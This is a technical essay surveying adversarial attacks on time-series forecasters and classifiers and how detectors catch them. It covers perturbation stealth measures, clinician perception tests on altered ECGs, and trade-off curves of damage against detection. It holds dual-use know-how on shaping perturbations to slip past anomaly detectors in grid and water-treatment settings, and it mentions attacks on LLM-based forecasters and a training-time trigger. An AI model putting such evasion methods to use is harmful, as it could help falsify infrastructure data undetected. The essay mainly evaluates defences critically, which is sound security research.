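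A more practical criterion is whether the altered window could pass for a genuine record, because the operator normally has only the altered version and can't measure its distance from the original. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on attacking classifiers of heartbeat recordings (ECGs), describes an attacker who submits another person's recording. That recording would look entirely genuine, however far it is from the patient's own, but a system that kept the patient's earlier recordings could expose the swap. Stealth therefore depends on what the observer knows as well as on the perturbation.

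### Two changes of the same size

Suppose hourly readings follow a smooth daily cycle, $x_t = \sin(2\pi t/24)$, for four days. One attacker alternates between adding and subtracting 0.1 from one reading to the next, and another adds 0.1 to every reading.

| | Clean cycle | Alternating ±0.1 | Offset of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm of the change | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Euclidean norm of the change | | 0.98 | 0.98 |
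| Step-to-step difference in the change | | ±0.2 | 0 |
| Largest step in the series | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Roughness of the series | 0.0023 | 0.162 | 0.0023 |
| Mean of the window | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Roughness here means the average of $(x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1})^2$, the measure Pialla and colleagues use. The expression in brackets is the change in slope at time $t$, so it is zero on a straight line.

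Both norms are identical, but the alternating change makes the series seventy times as rough. Near the daily peak, where neighbouring clean readings differ by only about 0.03, a chart would show an obvious sawtooth. A check on step size or roughness would detect this, but a check on the mean would miss it because the changes cancel out.

A constant offset of 0.1 passes the step and roughness checks, except for a single jump of 0.1 if the attack begins partway through the record. A check on the mean would detect the offset only if the true daily average is steady. If the weather often moves that average by 0.3, a shift of 0.1 doesn't stand out.

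The borrowed attacks tend to produce sawtooth patterns. FGSM changes each reading by exactly $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, so the perturbation jumps by $2\varepsilon$ wherever the gradient's sign differs between neighbours. Clipping in BIM often has the same effect. *SWAP* (2023), a paper on attacking series classifiers, finds FGSM generally less noticeable in images than in series, because extreme values in a series show up as sharp peaks. Chen and colleagues illustrate this by changing a few values by 0.1 in an array of numbers between −1 and 1. The difference is more prominent when they draw the array as a curve than as a strip of grey shades.

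### Smoothness

To avoid the sawtooth, Pialla and colleagues add a penalty on the steps within the perturbation $r$. Their attack on a classifier $f$, which they first presented in *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks* (2022), minimises

$$-\mu\, D_{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+r)\big) + \alpha\|r\|_2 + \lambda\sum_{i}|r_i - r_{i+1}|.$$

The first term rewards a change in the predicted class probabilities, the second keeps the perturbation small, and the third keeps it smooth. The sum in the third term over 96 readings is 19 for the alternating change and 0 for the offset.

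Pialla and colleagues plotted one example in which the smooth perturbation had the largest Euclidean norm but was the only one they couldn't see. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced the smallest perturbation, but its sawtooth pattern was still visible.

Smoothness also weakens the attack. Without the third term, the attack fooled the classifier more often on almost all of 128 datasets. Smoothness could weaken the attack far more against a forecaster that relies on differences between readings. When the forecast comes from the line through the last two readings, the alternating change can shift it by 19.3, as calculated earlier, whereas the offset shifts it by only 0.1.

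Chen and colleagues measure smoothness by the variance of the perturbation's steps. They say that a score of zero means a constant offset, but a steady ramp also scores zero because all its steps are equal. A ramp from −0.1 to 0.1 over the window rises by only 0.002 per reading, too little to see on a chart, yet it adds a false trend. If a forecaster extended the line of best fit by 96 steps, the ramp would shift its forecast by 0.30, two thirds of the largest shift possible within a perturbation budget of 0.1. Smoothness is therefore a poor safeguard when a forecaster extrapolates trends.

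Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view of what people notice in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*. They argue that fast oscillations look like noise, while slow components appear as level shifts that are easy to see. Their attack splits the perturbation into waves and deletes the slowest quarter, those below about one cycle per eight readings. In the example, this filter would delete the offset and keep the sawtooth.

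The two views probably suit different data. On a jagged series such as a share price, an alternating change of 0.1 could disappear among ordinary fluctuations, but on a smooth daily cycle it stands out. Gu and colleagues support their claim with plots, distances, and the amount of low-frequency content left in the perturbation. The last measure can't establish their claim, because their method removes low-frequency content by design.

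### Similarity of shape

Chen and colleagues cite perception studies in which people's rankings of how similar curves are matched DTW more closely than Euclidean distance. They rejected a differentiable version of DTW only because it was slow, taking 12.28 seconds per optimisation step compared with 0.05 for their smoothness measure. DTW would also suit some forecasts badly. Moving the evening peak by an hour barely increases the DTW distance, because DTW can stretch the time axis to compensate, but a grid operator may need to know the hour of the peak.

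Shen and Li use cosine similarity instead, in an attack on forecasters that Su and colleagues describe. The cosine similarity of two windows is

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2},$$

which is 1 when one window is a positive multiple of the other. The attack is BIM with a different clipping rule. After each step, it compares the original window with three candidates: the window raised by $\varepsilon$ throughout, the window lowered by $\varepsilon$ throughout, and the window with the current perturbation. It keeps the candidate with the highest similarity.

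In the example, the series with the alternating change and the series with the offset both have a cosine similarity of 0.990 with the clean cycle, so the measure doesn't distinguish a sawtooth from a smooth curve. It also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the same cycle swings around 20 instead of 0, both similarities exceed 0.9999.

Scaling is a more serious problem. Doubling every reading leaves the cosine similarity at exactly 1, so the rule as Su and colleagues print it would accept a record showing twice the true demand. Shen and Li's attack needs a separate limit on size to prevent this.

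### Few altered readings

An attacker can also leave most of the window unchanged. Wu and co-authors add a ranking step to ATSG, their FGSM variant that maximises the MAE. According to Su and colleagues, the attack first computes a perturbation for the whole window, then masks the readings to score how much each one matters to the forecast, and keeps the perturbation only at the most important readings. In *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, Liu and Jiang build a limit on the number of altered time steps into the optimisation, partly because changing an entire series is impractical in the real world.

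*Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from nVITA, a black-box attack that searches for $n$ changes, each defined by a time, a variable and an amount. The search may take thousands of rounds of queries to the forecaster. Xiao and colleagues train a small network on windows altered by nVITA to predict which readings to change, and by how much, without further queries. They count this as a gain in stealth too, because another observer, the company that runs the forecasting service, can see unusual traffic.

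In their plots, FGSM leaves a sawtooth across the whole series, while nVITA alters only a few points. But an attack that alters only a few points can still be noticeable. Pialla and colleagues argue that an attack on a single reading would be very noticeable, because the reading would need an extreme value to have enough effect. Gu and colleagues compare changing one point of a series to changing a whole line of an image.

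Even a small spike stands out on a smooth curve. If an attacker raises only the reading at one daily peak by 0.1, the average roughness of the window rises by about a quarter, which a check on the average might miss. But the change in slope at the peak is 0.27, four times the largest value in the clean cycle, so a check on the largest change in slope would catch the spike.

Su and colleagues add that changing only a few readings and keeping the altered series similar to the original make an attack hard to notice only within a single window. An attack that changes five readings per window may end up altering most of the record if it picks different readings as the window moves.

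### Changing a related series

A forecaster that reads many series at once gives the attacker another option. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, leave the series being forecast untouched and alter a few of the others. Their example is an attacker who wants to distort the forecast for one share and trades in other shares to move their prices. If $\mathcal I$ is the set of target series and $z$ the future values, the attack solves

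$$\min_\delta \big\|\mathbb{E}[\chi(z)] - t\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{i,\tau}|\delta^i_\tau| \le \eta,\;\; s(\delta) \le \kappa,\;\; \delta^{\mathcal I} = 0.$$

As in the work of Dang-Nhu and colleagues, $\chi$ is a statistic of the forecast and $t$ is the value the attacker wants it to have. To avoid outlier detection, the attacker keeps each change $\delta^i_\tau$, made to series $i$ at time $\tau$, within the limit $\eta$. The number of altered series, $s(\delta)$, may not exceed $\kappa$.

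One version of the attack runs PGD on all the series, adds up the absolute changes in each, and keeps the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals, excluding the targets. Another version draws the altered series at random from a distribution that the attacker optimises. Liu, Park and colleagues expect this to make the attack harder to detect.

An operator who inspects only the target series would find nothing wrong with it. The attack is easier to notice if someone also watches the other series. Readings at two neighbouring substations may normally rise and fall together, and a false reading at one of them breaks that pattern even if it looks normal on its own. The forecast can also reveal the attack. One target value that Liu, Park and colleagues mention is 100 times the original forecast, which any user would notice.

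### Frequencies already in the data

The alternating change adds a two-hour oscillation that the daily cycle doesn't contain. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, 2022) avoids such additions by building the perturbation mainly from frequencies already present in the data. The same perturbation works on any input, so the attacker needs to compute it only once. Fre-CW also penalises changes to the window's frequencies. *TSFAdv* uses frequencies to make a black-box attack more efficient, guiding it by how strongly the forecaster reacts to changes in the size and timing of each wave.

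A check for unfamiliar frequencies would miss a change in the timing of a familiar one. Adding $0.1\cos(2\pi t/24)$ to the daily cycle makes it half a per cent taller and shifts its peak 23 minutes earlier. No reading changes by more than 0.1, the mean stays the same, and the curve is practically as smooth as before. To notice the shift, the operator would need to compare the record with data from outside the window, such as earlier days or a neighbouring meter.

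### What people noticed

The most informative evidence from human observers comes from heartbeat recordings. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that PGD left square waves that don't occur in real heartbeats. They therefore optimised a perturbation that is smoothed with several weighted averages over neighbouring time steps before being added to the recording. Two clinical specialists then tried to tell the altered recording from the original in 100 pairs for each method.

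| Attack | Altered recordings identified |
|---|---|
| PGD | 95% |
| Smoothed attack | 62% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the smoothed recordings were hard to spot but not quite undetectable. The result supports Pialla and colleagues over Gu and colleagues, at least for ECGs, because averaging removes sharp edges and keeps slow changes. But averaging can also shrink a perturbation, which may explain part of the difference.

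Han and colleagues also tested the oracle's condition. On average, the specialists judged that 246.5 of 250 smoothed recordings belonged to the same class as their originals. The attack had changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the recordings that the network had first classified correctly. The altered recordings thus almost always kept their medical meaning, though the specialists could pick them out somewhat more often than chance.

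These experiments concern classifiers. There seems to be no published study in which people judged series altered to mislead a forecaster, so claims that such attacks are imperceptible are based on plots and perturbation norms.

Evidence from ECGs may not apply to other series. Cardiologists know what a heartbeat should look like, but few people know what a particular factory's electricity use should look like. The specialists in Han and colleagues' study also had the original beside each altered recording and knew that one of the two was false. An operator has neither advantage. A utility with a million meters can't have people inspect every chart, so a program would usually do it.

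## Damage against detection

A detector that checks meter readings gives each window of readings a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of altered windows that set off the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered windows that do. Changing the threshold moves both rates in the same direction, so a detection rate means little on its own, since a detector can reach 100% by flagging every window.

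To state the attacker's trade-off exactly, first choose a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and set the threshold to match it. Then, for each detection rate $\beta$ that the attacker will tolerate, find the largest error the attacker can cause:

$$C_\alpha(\beta) = \max_{\text{attacks}}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{error under attack}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack}) \le \beta.$$

The trade-off curve plots $C_\alpha(\beta)$ against $\beta$. It never falls as $\beta$ rises, because an attacker who tolerates more alarms can still use every attack allowed at a smaller $\beta$. The lower the curve, the better the detector protects the forecaster.

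### One budget, one point

Take the forecaster with weights $(0.2, -0.3, 1.1)$ again, and an attacker who can falsify only the latest reading, always by the same amount. The operator compares that reading with a neighbouring meter. On clean data the difference follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An alarm at differences beyond 1.96 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one beyond 2.58 gives 1%. With the shift in the forecast as the measure of damage, the curve is:

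| Change to the reading | Shift in the forecast | Detection rate, 5% false alarms | Detection rate, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 85% | 66% |

An experiment with $\varepsilon = 1$ gives one row of this table. The operator can't learn from it how much damage an attacker could do while keeping the detection rate below 8%.

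When the attacker can change several readings, testing an attack at a single budget may not give a point on the curve. Suppose the operator instead checks the step between the last two readings, which also has a standard deviation of 1. FGSM with a budget of 0.5 shifts the forecast by 0.8 and the step by 1, which raises the detection rate to 17% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Raising all three readings by 0.8 also shifts the forecast by 0.8 but leaves the step unchanged, so the detection rate stays at 5%. The larger perturbation does the same damage and is harder to detect. Running FGSM at ten budgets would trace a line for FGSM only, and the true curve could lie far above it.

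Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, derive such a curve for a related problem. Their attacker falsifies sensor readings to mislead an estimate of a machine's present state, not a forecast. The detector squares the prediction errors of $m$ sensors, scaled by their usual variation, and adds them up. On clean data this sum follows a chi-squared distribution. A fixed shift in the errors with squared scaled length $\lambda$ changes the distribution to a noncentral one, $\chi^2_m(\lambda)$. For a threshold $\tau$, the attacker can afford

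$$\lambda^* = \max\{\lambda : P(\chi^2_m(\lambda) > \tau) \le \beta\},$$

and for a linear system the largest damage is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda^*}$. The table above is the case of one sensor.

### Three meanings of "undetected"

In the table, an attacker who may not raise the alarm rate at all can do no damage. That holds only because this attacker adds the same amount every time. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, consider one who can read and rewrite every sensor value, and they separate three meanings of "stealthy":

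- A zero-alarm attack never sets off the alarm.
- A perturbation attack changes the alarm rate slightly.
- A hidden attack sets off the alarm exactly as often as clean data would.

An operator used to a few false alarms a month might become suspicious if a zero-alarm attack makes them stop. A hidden attack avoids this by setting off the alarm as often as clean data does, but its damage has no upper limit. If clean data sets off the alarm 5% of the time, a hidden attacker can make arbitrarily large changes in 5% of cases. Limiting the alarm rate therefore isn't enough to define a useful curve of damage against detection. One fix is to count only the damage that occurs without an alarm.

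In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) hold the detection rate at zero and plot the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. The usual plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate, called the ROC curve, uses the same attacks at every threshold. An attacker who adapts to each threshold would have a detection rate of zero everywhere, so the ROC curve would not measure the damage.

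In their experiments in a water-treatment plant, a simple model of the water's acidity, combined with a test that accumulates small deviations over time, caught every attack they first tried. When attackers adapted to the detector, a linear model couldn't stop them from pushing the pH below 5, where the water damages the equipment. This took them less than three minutes against the linear model and more than five against the best nonlinear one.

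Urbina and colleagues prefer the time between false alarms to the false-alarm rate because a small rate can mislead. If a utility checks a million meters every hour, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean windows would raise 1,000 false alarms an hour.

### Why F1 depends on the number of attacks

Many papers summarise a detector by its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real. If a share $q$ of the inputs is attacked, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $a$, then

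$$F_1 = \frac{2qd}{qd + q + (1-q)a}.$$

For a detector that flags $d = 80\%$ of attacked inputs and $a = 10\%$ of clean ones, F1 is 0.84 when 50% of inputs are attacked, 0.59 when 10% are, and 0.14 when 1% are. An attacker can therefore lower F1 by attacking less often, even though each attack is just as likely to be detected.

INTARG, a method by Tokgoz and colleagues, attacks only selected time steps. They tested it on minute-by-minute power use from one household and from 25 Texas houses in the Pecan Street data. A convolutional network predicts the next reading, and a second component, calibrated on recent data, gives an interval that should contain it. INTARG attacks when this interval is unusually wide compared with recent ones, which happens in fewer than 10% of steps. Tokgoz and colleagues compare INTARG with an attack that ignores the intervals.

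The detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many directions the data spread out in around a given point. With distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ from an input to its $k$ nearest neighbours, measured inside the network, the standard estimate is

$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated dimension of 1.4, and neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The estimate is higher when the distances are similar because most neighbours in a space with many dimensions are about equally far away. The detector relies on adversarial inputs tending to lie in regions where the estimate is higher than for clean data.

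The results for FGSM were:

| Data | $\varepsilon$ | RMSE, selective | RMSE, non-selective | F1, selective | F1, non-selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.369 |
| Household | 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.338 |
| Household | 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.237 | 0.172 | 0.274 |
| Pecan Street | 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 | 0.226 | 0.279 |
| Pecan Street | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 0.362 |
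| Pecan Street | 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 | 0.197 | 0.420 |

At face value, the selective attack does more damage and is harder to detect in every row. As the budget grows, F1 for the non-selective attack falls on the household data but rises on Pecan Street, so larger perturbations weren't always easier to detect by this measure.

Neither conclusion is secure. Tokgoz and colleagues compute the RMSE only on attacked steps and don't give the clean error on those steps. They also describe wide intervals as a sign of high confidence, although wide intervals usually indicate low confidence, and they say themselves that the intervals widen in volatile periods. INTARG therefore probably picks the steps where the forecaster is least certain and would make large errors even without an attack.

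The effect of the budget supports this suspicion. On the household data, tripling $\varepsilon$ raised the selective attack's RMSE by only 0.044, compared with 0.120 for the non-selective attack, and the ratio between the two RMSEs fell from 2.2 to 1.3. We would expect this if much of the 0.253 error was already there before the attack. The 2.42-fold error mentioned earlier compares the two attacks with each other, not with the clean error.

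The F1 scores are just as hard to interpret, because the paper gives neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate. If a tenth of the inputs were attacked, an F1 of 0.165 could mean that the detector caught 9% of the attacks with no false alarms, or that it caught 90% but also flagged every clean input. Tokgoz and colleagues say that the detector still caught a large share of the selective attacks and that false alarms lowered its score. In that case the attacks weren't hidden, and the detector was badly set. That explanation doesn't fit the result for a stronger variant of FGSM with momentum, which lowered F1 to 0.018 on the household data, because the detection rate there can't have exceeded about 9% if a tenth of the inputs were attacked.

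A fixed false-alarm rate would remove this ambiguity. *BadTime* (2025), a paper on attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a forecaster during training, reports results this way. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, two anomaly detectors caught at most 8% of the inputs containing the trigger, on average over six forecasters, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

### A detector in place of the budget

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, drop the norm budget altogether. They study Spacetime, a state-space model, which keeps a hidden state as recurrent networks do. An attack is stealthy by their definition if it doesn't raise the detector's alarm rate above the usual false-alarm rate $\alpha$. With $\mathcal S^\alpha$ as the set of such attacks and $H$ windows, the attacker solves

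$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal S^\alpha}\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j} \big\|f(x_j + a_j) - y_j\big\|_2^2.$$

This is the point on the trade-off curve where $\beta = \alpha$. Anand and Pappas argue that real attackers have to evade detectors rather than stay within an arbitrary size limit. They also point out that a detector may allow a perturbation that no size budget would. If the detector can't observe part of the model's hidden state, an attacker may be able to drive that part very far without triggering an alarm.

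Their algorithm is stricter than the definition, which allows the usual number of alarms. It follows the gradient and stops at the last perturbation that keeps the score below the threshold, so it causes no alarms. Hashemi and colleagues call this type of attack a zero-alarm attack.

The main experiment forecasts one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the past 84 hours. One detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to two numbers and rebuilds it, and it raises an alarm when the rebuilt version differs too much from the input. The other uses the Euclidean norm of the forecast error. Anand and Pappas trained the forecaster further on attacked windows for each detector, and once more with an ordinary limit on the input. On 50 test windows the results were:

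| Constraint on the attack | False alarms | Clean MAE | Size of attack | MAE under attack | MAE ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4–5 a month | 46.36 | 634.49 | 224.86 | 0.35 |
| Error norm | 2–3 a year | 46.20 | 236.09 | 107.87 | 0.46 |
| Limit on the input | | 46.35 | 397.04 | 153.91 | 0.39 |

Anand and Pappas prefer the autoencoder because the attacker did less damage per unit of perturbation against it. But a trade-off curve shows total damage, regardless of the perturbation's size. The attacker could cause twice as much error against the autoencoder as against the error norm, even though the autoencoder raised about 20 times as many false alarms. Relaxing its threshold to match the false-alarm rates would let the attacker do even more damage undetected. The error norm looks like the better detector here, though the two rows involve differently trained forecasters.

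This detector succeeds because it limits the forecast error, which the attacker wants to raise. In the attack algorithm, it compares the forecast with the true values and raises an alarm when the norm of the difference exceeds 400. Over 12 steps, this limits the RMSE to $400/\sqrt{12} \approx 115$, and the MAE can't be larger than the RMSE. The attack reached 107.87, close to this limit. However, an operator can apply this check only after the true values arrive, when decisions based on the forecast may already have been made.

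The same ceiling shows a problem with the river-flow data, one of three further datasets. The threshold there was 10, so no forecast that passes the check can have an MAE above 2.9, but the forecaster's clean MAE was 10.62. Unless the threshold and the errors are in different units, the detector must have flagged many clean windows.

Anand and Pappas also derive an attack that needs no access to the forecaster, though it does need the threshold and the true values. If $\beta_c$ is the cosine similarity between forecast $\hat y$ and truth $y$, the squared forecast error is

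$$\|\hat y - y\|_2^2 = \|\hat y\|_2^2 - 2\beta_c\|\hat y\|_2\|y\|_2 + \|y\|_2^2.$$

For a given similarity, this equation gives how long the forecast vector can be before the error reaches the threshold $\delta$. A solution exists only if $\delta \ge \|y\|_2\sqrt{1-\beta_c^2}$. With the similarity of 0.9907 that they use, the threshold must be at least 14% of the length of the true sequence. A more accurate forecaster makes this condition easier to meet and lets the attacker use a longer forecast vector under the same threshold.

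With the error-norm detector, the two attacks gave these MAEs:

| Data | Clean | Gradient attack | Attack without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

The gradient attack had almost no effect on the births forecasts, but the cruder method more than doubled their error under the same threshold. A researcher who ran only the gradient attack would have greatly underestimated the damage possible at that threshold.

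Training on attacked windows can also make a forecaster more accurate without making it harder to disturb. With the autoencoder, such training cut the attacked MAE on river flow from 12.06 to 10.10, but the clean MAE fell further, from 10.62 to 7.35. The attack therefore added 1.4 to the error before this training and 2.8 after it.

### Comparing forecasts from parts of a window

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* proposes a detector for forecasters that accept windows of any length, such as language-model forecasters. The detector splits a window into shorter series, for instance the odd-numbered and the even-numbered readings, and runs the model on each. If the window is clean, the forecasts should be similar. An attack designed for the full window tends to affect the shorter series differently, so the detector raises an alarm when the average correlation between the forecasts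 falls below a threshold. The operator sets this threshold using only clean data.

The paper uses "false acceptance rate" for missed attacks and "false rejection rate" for false alarms. Converted to the terms used here, with false alarms first and detection second, the results against the black-box attack of Liu and colleagues were:

| Forecaster | ETTh2 (transformer readings) | Romanian electricity | Northern Illinois demand |
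|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–4.5%, 97–100% | 0%, 93–96% | 0.7–5.2%, 95–99% |
| Time-LLM | 7.2%, 91% | 1.0%, 98% | 3.5%, 99% |
| TimesFM | 2.9%, 98% | 0%, 100% | 3.9%, 99% |

The ranges for TimeGPT come from three ways of thinning the window. The results are strong, but the samples are small. For TimeGPT on ETTh2, one false alarm in 66 windows gives a rate of 1.5%. The thresholds were set for false-alarm rates of 0.7% to 1.5%, but some detectors raised several times as many false alarms as planned. At one forecast an hour, a false-alarm rate of 3.9% means roughly one false alarm a day.

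For TimesFM on ETTh2, changing the detection threshold raised the detection rate from 91% to 97% and the false-alarm rate from 1.9% to 5.8%. The attacks stayed the same, so these figures are points on an ROC curve, not on the trade-off curve between damage and detection.

The more damaging attacks were no harder to detect. On the Illinois data, FGSM, BIM and PGD with full access to TimesFM raised its MAE from 0.257 to between 0.534 and 0.665, compared with 0.425 for the black-box attack. The detector caught at least 99% of each type of attack, at a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. All four results lie at the right-hand end of the trade-off curve, where nearly every attack is detected. The operator also needs to know how much damage an attack can do when it is rarely detected.

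The paper's list of missed attacks suggests that about 30% of them escaped detection because they had no effect on the error. The rest could be severe. On one Illinois window, an undetected attack tripled the MAE from 0.406 to 1.245. Over the six missed Illinois windows in the list, the average MAE rose from 0.49 to 0.81, or 64%, almost the same percentage as over all attacked windows. This small sample gives no sign that missed attacks are generally harmless.

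An attacker who knows about the detector could do better still. The paper argues that the operator can choose the thinning and the comparisons at random, and counts 63 ways to combine the similarity scores from four copies. It shows that the detector works with various settings, but not that an attacker who prepares for all of them would fail. The test it calls adaptive uses a sparse attack that changes 40% of the readings. The detector caught 99% of the sparse attacks and 98% of the ordinary ones. The sparse attack was not optimised to avoid the detector, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who tries to avoid it.

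Anand and colleagues ran a small test of that kind, again on state estimates. They added a second detector that compares each reading with a forecast by TimesFM. An attack designed to avoid only the first detector moved the estimate by 0.637. When the attacker could also query the second detector and had to avoid both, the deviation fell to 0.007 on average over ten trials. But the attacker had only 20 rounds of search for each attack, so a longer search might find more damaging attacks.
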